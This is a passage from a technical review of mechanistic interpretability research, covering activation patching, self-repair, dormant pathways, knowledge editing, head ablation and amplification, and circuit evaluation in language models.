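In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) patched individual heads in models that process images and text, including Gemma 4 26B-A4B. The task resembles the ABA rule. The model sees two pictures with the same pattern, such as small, large, small, and has to choose between new objects in that pattern and familiar objects in a different one. In each of the seven models they patched, a few heads accounted for most of the effect.

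The top head was always in the second half of the model, but its relative depth ranged from 0.51 to 0.97, with both extremes in Gemma 4 models. It is also uncertain what these heads do. The two prompts in each pair differed in whether the matching picture was A or B, so a head that only passes on the final letter would also score highly. That would fit the two largest Gemma models, where the top head is in the second-to-last layer. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by using pairs in which the rule changed but the answer didn't.

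Zeroing the three top heads in Gemma 4 26B-A4B lowered its accuracy on direct answers from 100 per cent to 50, which is chance. With those heads still zeroed, the model scored 100 per cent when it reasoned step by step first. The heads are necessary only when the model answers immediately, as most patching experiments require.

There is still little evidence about which components matter during longer reasoning. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) copies attention heads' outputs from runs with written reasoning into runs without it, on 32 arithmetic word problems. Average recovery of the answer's margin was only 0.178, even with heads chosen separately for each problem. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) studies Qwen3's thinking mode at four model sizes but patches whole attention layers and MLP blocks, so it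 can't show which heads matter.

Patching a single head doesn't always work in newer models either. In *Borrowed Geometry* (2026), which uses a frozen Gemma 4 31B, copying one head's output from one run into another never transferred the information that determined the answer. The head still mattered on one task, where the patch lowered accuracy from 94 to 56 per cent while patching a control head had no effect.

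### The largest and newest models

The largest models in this literature have about 70 billion parameters and came out between 2022 and 2024. The newest models have about half as many parameters or fewer.

| Model | Released | Intervention | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2024 | Patching heads, function vectors | Opiełka and colleagues |
| Chinchilla 70B | 2022 | Patching heads and MLP blocks, multiple choice | Lieberum and colleagues |
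| Llama 3.1 70B | 2024 | Patching heads, abstract rules | Yang and colleagues |
| InternVL3 38B | 2025 | Patching heads, visual patterns | Minegishi and colleagues |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 2026 | Replacing experts, exam questions | Xu and colleagues |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | Patching heads, visual patterns | Minegishi and colleagues |

Minegishi and colleagues also gave their task to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but could only record the answers. Patching requires access to a model's activations, which the companies that run these models don't give outside researchers. For the most capable models, the claim that an ability is located in a few heads is therefore extrapolated from smaller ones.

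## When does patching point to the wrong place?

Even with full access to a model's activations, a patching experiment can miss a component that matters or pick out one that doesn't. The rest of the model keeps running after the intervention and may behave in ways it wouldn't on an ordinary prompt.

### Self-repair

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that, for most attention layers in Chinchilla 7B, removing the layer lowers the logit of the model's top answer by less than the layer directly adds to it. One would expect the logit to fall by at least that much, since later components that depend on the layer may fail too. The paper tested this on 1,209 factual-knowledge prompts, removing each layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts.

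Later layers made up for about 70 per cent of the effect of removing a middle layer, so removing a layer that adds 2.0 to the logit might lower it by only 0.6. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more than usual. Late MLP blocks normally lower the logit of the top answer, and they lowered it less when an earlier attention layer stopped promoting that answer. Chinchilla 7B compensated for removed layers even though its developers didn't use dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout produced the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

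In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied single heads on ordinary text in several model families. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the model overcompensated and predicted the token better without the head.

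Part of this repair comes from nothing more than layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before the model converts it to logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, and everything left in the stream counts for more. If $S$ and $S'$ are the scaling factors before and after the removal, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect, then

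$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the right token's logit is 15, a head supplies 0.5 of it, and removing the head makes $S/S'$ equal to 1.02. The logit falls by 0.51 and rises by 0.30, a net loss of 0.21. The 2 per cent change in scale therefore offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that, in many layers, this offset is on average around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

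Another part comes from neurons that cancel what earlier components write. Suppose a head raises a logit by 1.0 and a later neuron responds by lowering it by 0.7. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. It's arguable whether this result is misleading, because the head's net contribution to the answer was 0.3. With a true backup, which does nothing until the main head is removed, ablation clearly understates what the main head does in the intact model.

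Some cancelling happens all the time. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer had written, mostly in the first two-thirds of the model. The average cosine similarity between neighbours was about −0.2, so if both layers write vectors of the same length, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. That is far less than 70 per cent, and GPT-2, where researchers first saw backup heads, doesn't show the pattern at all, so routine correction can't fully explain self-repair.

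Rushing and Nanda suggest that models compensate for damage they never suffer in use because many layers refine whatever provisional answer is in the residual stream. On this view, a backup name mover is a later head that can also move names, but usually doesn't because an earlier head already has. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backups the residual stream that the main name movers normally read, the backups started moving names. They saw no sign of self-repair in induction heads, which doesn't fit this explanation, but they mention this only as an informal observation. That observation is also in tension with Saldaña Ulloa's finding that GPT-2 small copies just as well without its top induction head.

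Self-repair makes small drops in performance hard to interpret, but it doesn't cast doubt on large ones, such as the 40-point loss when Bair and colleagues removed five maths heads. Rushing and Nanda also point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so a search can considerably underestimate the importance of those few and still identify them. It is most likely to misclassify components of borderline importance.

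### Dormant pathways

Researchers who want to know what a component represents often patch a single direction in its activations instead of the whole activation. If $h$ is the activation in the current run, $h'$ the activation from the other run and $v$ a vector of length 1, the patched activation is

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + \big((h' - h)\cdot v\big)\,v$$

This replaces the part of $h$ that lies along $v$ and leaves the rest unchanged. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how it can go wrong in a network with one input, three hidden units and one output. An input $x$ gives the hidden values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $0 \times h_1 + 2 \times h_2 + 1 \times h_3$, which equals $x$. Only $h_3$ carries the signal, because $h_1$ varies with the input but isn't connected to the output, and $h_2$ is connected but dormant (always zero).

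Now run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5:

| Direction patched | Hidden values after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ in equal parts | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch works perfectly, although patching either of its two units alone has no effect. The variation in $h_1$ moves the activation along the combined direction, and half of that movement is in $h_2$, which then affects the output for the first time. An experimenter who looked only at the output would conclude that this direction represents the input.

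Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on the indirect-object task. The S-inhibition heads pass on the position of the repeated name, and the name movers in later layers use it. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads and contributes very little. The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a direction in this block that carries the position. DAS trains a direction by gradient descent until patching it changes the output as intended. They did the same in the residual stream, which the information must pass through. They then tested each direction without the part that the next weight matrix ignores.

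| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

In GPT-2 small, patching the whole MLP activation doesn't reduce the logit difference, but patching one direction found by searching within it removes almost half. Most of that effect disappears without the direction's disconnected part, which can't influence the output by itself because the MLP's output weights map it to zero. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. At least three-quarters of the dimensions available to the search are disconnected, because the MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the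 residual stream.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that a direction can fail the same test even when it carries the signal. In the toy network, $h_3$ is the only direction that carries the signal, but it too has a disconnected part, because raising $h_3$ by 2 and lowering $h_2$ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. When they remove this part from $h_3$ and patch what remains, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would classify $h_3$ as an illusion.

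However, the output is 1.8 only because Wu and colleagues didn't rescale the vector to length 1 after removing part of it. With rescaling, the output is 5 and $h_3$ passes. They mistakenly say in a footnote that rescaling would make the problem worse. Rescaling doesn't fix the test either, because the misleading direction then gives 5 as well. The toy network has a single output, so only one direction affects it, and every candidate reduces to that direction once the disconnected part is removed. The example therefore illustrates how a dormant pathway works, but not whether the test can detect one.

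Wu and colleagues also doubt the result in GPT-2 small, because the MLP direction flipped only 4.2 per cent of answers. They regularly get much higher figures in their own work, around 85 per cent in one case, and take 4.2 per cent to mean that nothing was found. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually contribute to the same task, so a component that consistently removes half of the logit difference is important even if it rarely flips the answer alone. More fundamentally, Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and regard these directions as facts about how the network represents information.

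The first two rows of the GPT-2 table best support Makelov and colleagues, because they don't depend on the disputed test. If the MLP block passed on the position of the name, patching the whole block should shift the answer the right way, but it doesn't. Patching whole heads is less prone to this problem because it doesn't involve training a direction to produce the desired output.

### Unnatural activations

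The patched hidden values (3, 2, 1) never occur when the toy network runs normally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that patching easily produces such states. Suppose the activations for one kind of prompt fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle at a distance of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ from the centre. The same thing eventually happens with any shape except a box whose sides line up with the axes. Grant and colleagues also measured three common methods, including DAS, on real models, and in each case the altered activations differed from natural ones.

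This is harmless if the change lies entirely in directions that the next weight matrix ignores, because it then has no effect on the rest of the model. But it can also activate a pathway that natural inputs never use. In one example from Grant and colleagues, a small network assigns inputs to class A if any of three units in its second layer is active. Class A inputs activate the first or second unit, class B inputs activate none, and no natural input activates the third. Grant and colleagues took the average difference between the two classes and added it to each of two class B activations. Both switched to class A, as intended, but one did so through the first unit, as a natural input might, and the other entirely through the third.

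The same patch can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. In a version of the network extended with a third class, C, and an extra input, setting that input to 0.8 made the patched network answer C, although 0.8 isn't enough to produce C without the patch. An experimenter who tested the patch only with the extra input at zero would have missed this.

The departure matters if the claim is that the model uses this direction on ordinary prompts. It may not matter if the claim is only that the direction can control the output, since that can be true whichever route the effect takes.

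Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can detect the harmful cases. They planted hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia 1.4B and 6.9B, and Qwen 2.5 7B. The pathways stay inactive on every normal prompt in the test, so the models' answers don't change. However, an intervention that pushes the model into an unusual state can activate them. Liu and Chen could then switch the pathways off and see which successful interventions had depended on them. The two main tasks were subject-verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she".

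An obvious way to detect misleading patches is to measure how far the patched activation is from natural ones. Another way is to measure the patch's effect on later layers, by rerunning the model with each later MLP neuron held within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer and measuring how much of the answer's lead disappears. A third version first moves each layer's activations towards similar natural ones. The table shows how well these detectors separated interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway from those that succeeded properly, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

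| Detector | Pathway pushes neurons out of range | All neurons stay in range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from nearby natural activations | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Holding later neurons in range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Moving towards natural activations first | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from natural activations is misleading on many of these tests, because the interventions that worked through a planted pathway were often closer than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can be enough to trigger a planted pathway, while changing the answer properly often takes a larger one.

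The high scores in the middle column partly follow from the setup, because holding neurons in range has nearly the same effect as switching off a pathway that works by pushing them out of range. The last column is the harder test because each neuron has a normal value and only the combination is unusual. No detector in that column was reliable across all the models and tasks.

Training a direction made the problem much worse. When Liu and Chen ran DAS on models with the more visible pathways, 81 to 100 per cent of its successful patches on the pronoun task went through those pathways. This result doesn't show how often such pathways exist in real models. When Liu and Chen replaced the whole residual stream at one position in the unmodified models, none of the successful patches relied on out-of-range neurons. But this check for out-of-range neurons catches at most 2.6 per cent of the cases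 where every neuron stays in range, so it can't rule those out.

Some suspicious cases did appear in the unmodified Qwen model. With the most obvious directions excluded, DAS rarely succeeded on subject-verb agreement, but about 30 per cent of its successes depended heavily on out-of-range neurons. Nobody can confirm that these successes used the wrong pathway, because the unmodified model has no planted pathway to switch off.

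### Effects that don't add up

A perfectly natural patch can still give a misleading measure of one component. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the gap between noising and denoising measures how much a component's effect depends on the rest of the model:

$$\text{interaction} = \underbrace{(M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{noised}})}_{\text{noising effect}} - \underbrace{(M_{\text{denoised}} - M_{\text{corrupted}})}_{\text{denoising effect}}$$

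In GPT-2 small, name mover 9.9 has a denoising effect of 2.575, the largest of all 144 heads. Its noising effect is only 0.294, which ranks twelfth, so the interaction is −2.281. By contrast, all nine heads that detect the repeated name are in the top 26 by noising. Only one of them is in the top 26 by denoising, because their output helps only when later heads are also working from the clean prompt. Ranking heads by either measure alone therefore misses part of this circuit.

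The interaction can be large only if the component's output and the rest of the model's activations both change a lot between the two prompts, and the later layers respond nonlinearly to the combination. Very similar prompts therefore keep it small. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues made corrupted prompts by swapping the two names, the rankings from noising and denoising had a correlation of 0.919. With three unrelated names, the correlation was 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it fell to 0.15. Similar prompts aren't always better, though. With the names swapped, noising ranked none of the four induction heads in the top 26.

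Some benchmarks make this problem hard to detect. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from known programs, so they can check the answer. In 99 of 129 such models, the interactions were essentially zero, so a method can do well on them and still do poorly on a real language model.

Groups of heads also interact. Replacing the outputs of all 26 heads in the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Replacing the outputs of just the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit's outputs had also been replaced. These 118 heads help the model when the circuit is intact but push it towards the wrong name when it isn't, so no single number measures how much they matter.

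These measurements also only partly support the account of the backup heads. Head 10.2 behaves like a backup: its noising effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are removed. But three other heads that Wang and colleagues classed as backups (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) matter about as much with the name movers as without them. Kadu and colleagues found that changes elsewhere barely affected one link in this circuit. That may well be right for that link, but it isn't safe to assume the same of the others.

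### Several valid circuits and unstable scores

Sometimes no experiment could identify a single right location, because more than one answer is correct. Wu and colleagues give the example of a network that computes $x$ as $x - x + x$. One can say that the first term carries the input to the output and the other two cancel, or that the last term carries it and the first two cancel, and both descriptions fit the network's behaviour.

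Makelov and colleagues concede that this is true of their toy network, where rotating the axes of the hidden layer gives the misleading direction the role of $h_3$. They reply that in a real model the rotation would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP block and the residual stream. Non-uniqueness is therefore a bigger problem for directions, which researchers can choose freely, than for heads and MLP blocks, which the architecture fixes. The problem gets worse if researchers also allow nonlinear transformations of the activations. Both Grant and colleagues and Liu and Chen cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that a flexible enough transformation can match any network to any algorithm.

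Patching whole components can still mislead. Méloux and colleagues found several valid circuits for the same behaviour in toy networks, and the Pythia models seem to have interchangeable routes for copying. Finding one circuit therefore doesn't show that it is the only one.

Faithfulness scores can change a great deal with the details of the test, which makes them hard to use for choosing between candidates. Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite Miller and colleagues (2024), among others, for evidence that the scores vary with the ablation method, the prompts and even the sample drawn from a dataset. For example, when Wang and colleagues replaced the heads outside the indirect-object circuit with averages, the circuit kept 87 per cent of the logit difference, a loss of about 0.46. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the same list of heads using outputs from individual corrupted prompts instead,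 the loss was 1.44, about three times as large, though the two experiments also differ in other ways.

Circuits can also fail more formal tests, such as those Shi and colleagues (2024) used to check whether published circuits are faithful, complete and minimal. On the indirect-object task, they too found that knocking out the circuit did more damage than knocking out the complete model, though they removed edges instead of heads. Under such an ablation, a circuit can appear to account for more than 100 per cent of the behaviour, so a large drop after removing it doesn't show that the circuit is complete.

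### Checks for each problem

The most useful check for self-repair is to remove a head together with its suspected backups. Rushing and Nanda also recommend holding the layer normalisation factor fixed during an ablation and not replacing a head's output with zeros. For one head in Pythia 160M, using zeros triggered the rescaling effect on every token they examined, compared with about 91 per cent when they used outputs from other text.

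Testing a claim about a direction requires patching the whole component too. If patching the direction changes the answer but patching the whole component doesn't, as in GPT-2's MLP block, the model probably doesn't normally use that direction. Directions can also be found without looking at the output. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) divides the residual stream into groups of directions that are as independent of each other as possible, then patches each group. In five tests based on known circuits in GPT-2 small, the effects were concentrated in a few groups. The average score was 0.71, compared with 0.21 for random divisions, on a scale where 1 means that a single group has all the effect. Because this search doesn't select directions for their effect on the answer, it doesn't favor dormant pathways, though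 it could still find one.

Researchers who do train directions can penalise unnatural activations. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a penalty used by Grant and colleagues brought patched activations closer to natural ones without making the patches less accurate. Liu and Chen's results suggest that staying close to natural activations at the patched position isn't enough. They penalised unusual activity in later layers instead. In GPT-2 small, at least 98.5 per cent of DAS successes on the pronoun task went through the more visible pathways without this penalty, and under 5 per cent did with it. When they barred DAS from the genuine directions, the penalty made it succeed less often, but nearly all of the remaining successes still used a planted pathway. Grant and colleagues also advise testing each patch in varied contexts, since some side effects appear only in certain ones.

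Checking single components for interactions takes little compute. Each component needs one noising run and one denoising run, so Llama 3.1 8B needs 2,112 patched runs per pair of prompts, compared with 1,056 for noising or denoising alone. Testing every pair of components would take more than 550,000 runs, and testing every larger group is impractical, so researchers need some idea of which components work together before they start.

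More than one circuit can explain the same behavior, and no check fully solves this problem. Repeating the search on fresh prompts shows which components it finds repeatedly, and scoring the circuit with at least two ablation methods shows how much its faithfulness score depends on the method.

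## Does knowing the location let one predict or change behaviour?

A circuit can pass all of these checks and still be a poor guide to where to intervene. Every component adds to the same residual stream, so one layer's output can outweigh another's. Suppose that, after "The Eiffel Tower is in", the MLP blocks in layers 5 to 9 raise the logit of "Paris" by 6. Patching would correctly locate the model's recall of the fact in those blocks. But a researcher who wants the answer "Rome" could leave them unchanged and alter the MLP block in layer 15 to raise the logit of "Rome" by 10.

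### Tracing facts and editing them

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, the noise-based form of denoising, to locate factual recall in the middle MLP layers, and used the results to choose where to edit. Their editing method, ROME, changes one weight matrix in one MLP block so that the model gives a new answer to a factual prompt.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this choice on 652 facts known to GPT-J. They measured an edit's success as

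$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises it from 0.02 to 0.51 scores 0.5.

Tracing was a poor guide to where to edit, because facts with a strong tracing effect at a layer were generally no easier to rewrite there. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8 per cent.

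These figures are slightly weaker evidence against tracing than they look, because ROME's scores left little variation to explain. Its average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods, and other goals such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In these experiments, the choice of layer explained much less of the variation, 58.5 per cent on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 points. Tracing was most useful when they made the editing problem resemble it, by adding noise to the subject and training the model to give the right answer anyway.

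They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model accumulates in others. If so, tracing can correctly identify where a model carries a fact without showing where to change it.

### What later work has found

The best layer for editing seems to depend more on the model than on the fact. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) edited GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 3 12B at every layer. They compared the best single layer for a whole dataset with the best layer for each fact. On one dataset, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 98.7 per cent of the time with the single layer and 100 per cent with the best layer for each fact. The gap was larger on a dataset of biographies (82.6 and 89.0 per cent), but editing the layer chosen by causal tracing produced the new answer only 68.9 per cent of the time there.

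Datta and colleagues also developed a faster method, which scores a layer by how closely its gradients for the old and new answers align. It usually chose better layers than causal tracing, which still beat random choice. So tracing is somewhat useful for choosing a layer for a model, even if it reveals little about individual facts.

This distinction helps explain results that seem to contradict Hase and colleagues. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.98 between tracing and editing success in one diffusion model, LLaDA, and 0.33 in another, Dream. These correlations are across layers, whereas Hase and colleagues' −0.13 is across facts at a single layer, so both kinds of result could hold in the same model. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), which found better edits at layers and words with stronger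 tracing effects, also compares locations rather than facts.

Tracing may be unreliable for individual facts because its result can change with the wording of the prompt. For example, *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced three prompts about the location of the Eiffel Tower to layers 12, 16 and 20, though this is only one fact.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that the problem is how researchers choose the location. They expect causal tracing, which measures effects on the output, to favour components that extract a fact and turn it into an answer. They instead searched for the earlier MLP layers that look the fact up. For sports facts, these were the layers where a simple classifier rapidly got better at reading an athlete's sport from the model's activations. For other facts, they used path patching first to find the components that write the answer, then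 to find the MLP blocks that feed into those components.

Researchers fine-tuned only the chosen components in Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B to change the sport that the model associates with particular athletes. Edits to the lookup layers carried over to multiple-choice questions much better than edits placed by other methods, including edits to random MLP blocks, and were harder to undo. Retraining the models on the true sports of half of the edited athletes restored up to 63 per cent of the facts about the other half after edits placed by causal tracing, but only about 20 per cent after edits to the lookup layers.

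Location therefore seems to matter more for replacing a piece of knowledge than for changing the answer to one prompt. But when Guo and colleagues changed the sport of every athlete in one sport, such as basketball, to golf, most choices of location worked about equally well.

### Does a successful edit confirm the location?

Researchers often test a proposed location by editing it and checking whether the behaviour changes as expected. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows that this can be very weak evidence. The paper studies truthfulness in Alpaca 7B, starting with the 16 attention heads whose outputs best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed "truthful" vector to each head's output worked much better at these heads than at random ones, which seems to confirm the location.

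They then trained the edits to be as effective as possible. Edits at the 16 chosen heads now worked about as well as fine-tuning the output weights of every attention layer, but edits at 16 random heads often did too. They also edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and five of these single-head edits were just as effective. None of the five heads was especially good at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

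A trained edit can add information that the component never carried, just as a trained direction can activate a dormant pathway. Experimenters have less freedom to introduce such effects when they copy a head's own output, as in ordinary patching and in steering with function or concept vectors.

### Can removing heads improve a model?

Some ablations destroy a model's mathematical ability, but others improve it. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, searched for helpful ablations in three models with about 3 billion parameters each. They zeroed every head in turn on one set of problems and kept the ten whose removal helped most. They then tried every combination of up to three of those ten, chose the best, and tested it on separate problems. These are the percentages of correct answers before and after removal:

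| Task | SmolLM3 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 70.4 → 83.5 | 89.5 → 90.9 | 68.0 → 74.3 |
| Python exercises (MBPP) | 50.4 → 52.0 | 60.4 → 62.2 | 47.8 → 53.0 |
| Yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ) | 82.6 → 84.9 | 80.2 → 82.4 | 78.7 → 81.3 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 75.8 → 77.1 | 75.0 → 76.7 | 71.6 → 73.8 |

Any one of the smaller gains could be luck. SmolLM3's gain on MBPP, for instance, is eight exercises out of 500. But its gain on Arithmetic is 131 problems out of 1,000, and chance alone is unlikely to make all 12 results positive.

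Nguyen and colleagues suggest that such heads could come from conflicts between tasks during training. They prove that this can happen in a simplified model, which has one attention layer with three heads and predicts a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose the inputs U, V and W are each randomly 1 or −1. In task A, the model receives U and V, and the right answer is V. In task B, it receives U and W, and the right answer is 2U + W. The ideal weight on U is 0 for task A and 2 for task B. A model trained equally on both learns a weight of 1, which gives a mean squared error of 1 on each task.

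If the initial weights are small enough, gradient descent puts nearly all of the weight on U into one head. The same happens for V and W, and each input is equally likely to end up in any of the three heads. The chance that U's head carries neither of the other two is therefore (2/3)² = 4/9. Removing a head that carries only U changes the weight on U from 1 to 0, which lowers the error on task A from 1 to 0 and raises the error on task B from 1 to 4. So a head can harm one task even after training has found the best compromise between both.

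The proof relies on features that are fixed in advance and weight matrices that can't mix them, so it doesn't show that the same thing happened in the three language models. If the same thing did happen, removing the heads should make some other task worse. The experiments measured the effect of each removal only on the task it was chosen for, so they don't test this prediction.

### Amplifying the reliable heads

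One can also strengthen helpful heads instead of removing harmful ones. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) did this in *Failure by Interference* for a simple coding task, closing the right number of parentheses. The correct continuation of `print(str(str(456`, for example, is three closing parentheses, which all the models tested represent as a single token. The seven models, from GPT-2 small to three models of about 7 billion parameters, were always right when the answer was one or two parentheses. Most did badly on three or four, and all four GPT-2 models scored zero on four.

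Rai and colleagues converted each head's output directly into token scores and checked whether it favoured the right number of parentheses. One head in CodeLlama 7B, L30H0, was right almost 100 per cent of the time across all four versions of the task, compared with 96 per cent for the whole model. Most of the other accurate heads were accurate on only one version, which a head can achieve by always favouring the same number of parentheses. Many heads also raised the scores of wrong answers along with the right one. Rai and colleagues conclude that the models contain sound mechanisms for the task, and make mistakes when faulty ones outweigh them.

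They then ranked the heads by how reliably they promoted the right token and multiplied the outputs of the top heads by between 1.1 and 2. With ten heads amplified, GPT-2 XL's accuracy rose from zero to about 100 per cent on both three and four parentheses. Only GPT-2 small failed to improve much on four. Amplifying 20 heads hardly changed general coding scores in CodeLlama 7B and Pythia 6.9B, but raised Llama 2 7B's score from 11.6 to 17.1 per cent.

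The same approach also helped with arithmetic, but less consistently. Pythia 6.9B improved from 14.4 to 34.7 per cent on multiplication, while Llama 3 8B gained only 2 points on addition and GPT-2 XL still couldn't add at all.

These results show that the models already had the information they needed for the parentheses. They are weaker evidence that faulty mechanisms cause the errors, because amplifying a correct signal would also help if that signal were simply too weak. Suppressing the supposedly faulty heads would test that explanation more directly.

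Rai and colleagues also amplified heads that they ranked by activation patching. This worked about as well in models with over a billion parameters, but not in the smaller ones. Patching also finds heads that do intermediate steps, and amplifying these too much can reduce accuracy even when the task depends on them. In GPT-2 medium, amplifying ten reliable heads gave an accuracy of about 100 per cent. Also amplifying five heads that patching had identified at earlier positions in the prompt reduced it to 4 per cent.

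### Do stable circuits predict generalisation?

Even if a location doesn't show where to intervene, it might help predict when a model will fail. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, proposes that a model generalises well if it uses the same circuit throughout a task. Sun scores every edge by the effect of ablating it and compares the scores between parts of the task:

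$$\text{stability} = \min_{S}\; \mathbb{E}_{s,s'}\big[\rho(c_s, c_{s'})\big]$$

Here $S$ is a way of dividing the task into parts, $s$ and $s'$ are two of the parts, $c_s$ is the list of edge scores for part $s$, and $\rho$ is the rank correlation. The minimum is over the divisions that the researcher considers.

Sun studied addition in Gemma 2 2B, dividing the sums into 64 groups by the number of digits in each number. The model used noticeably different circuits when the first number was longer than when the second was longer, although the order doesn't change the answer. It was generally better when the first number was longer, in some cases by more than 20 points.

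The second test ran phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on logical expressions. In expressions whose only operator is "not", adding parentheses doesn't change the answer, but it changed the circuit and lowered accuracy by 40 per cent. When the expressions also contained "and", parentheses again changed the circuit, but accuracy was more stable. Sun argues that this is expected, because parentheses can change the meaning of these expressions. A change in the circuit is therefore evidence of a flaw only if the model's method should have stayed the same, and the researcher has to know this in advance.

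De Varda and colleagues tested this more directly with their sums in digits and words. A model almost always failed on a sum in words if it didn't engage the circuit it used for digits. Engaging the circuit predicted success less reliably. Even so, whether a model engaged the circuit predicted which problems it would solve at least as well as classifiers trained on thousands of examples did.

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) report that features with a causal role in a model's behaviour were better predictors of whether it would be right on unfamiliar kinds of input than features chosen without regard to that role. The tasks included symbol manipulation and recalling facts.

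### Do circuits reproduce a model's mistakes?

A circuit that explains how a model performs a task should also give the wrong answer when the model does. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing the answers of circuits and full models, separately for prompts the full models got right and prompts they got wrong.

GPT-2 small makes few mistakes on indirect object identification, 884 in 100,000 test prompts. With the rest of the model replaced by average activations, the hand-built circuit and three automatically found ones gave the same answer as the model on 97.3 to 99.5 per cent of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4 to 41.7 per cent of those it got wrong. The hand-built circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 but reproduced only 15.2 per cent of the errors. Because errors are rare, a circuit can miss most of them and still get a high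 average score.

The rarity of wrong answers doesn't fully explain why a circuit matches fewer of them than of right ones. Gemma 2 2B got 38.4 per cent of the hard science questions wrong in the data used to find its circuit, yet with 1 per cent of the edges, the circuit matched 80.3 per cent of the model's right answers and 54.4 per cent of its wrong ones.

Models may also be less certain when they are wrong, which would make their wrong answers easier to disrupt. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers with similar margins, some of the gaps on science questions shrank or disappeared, but the gaps on indirect object identification remained.

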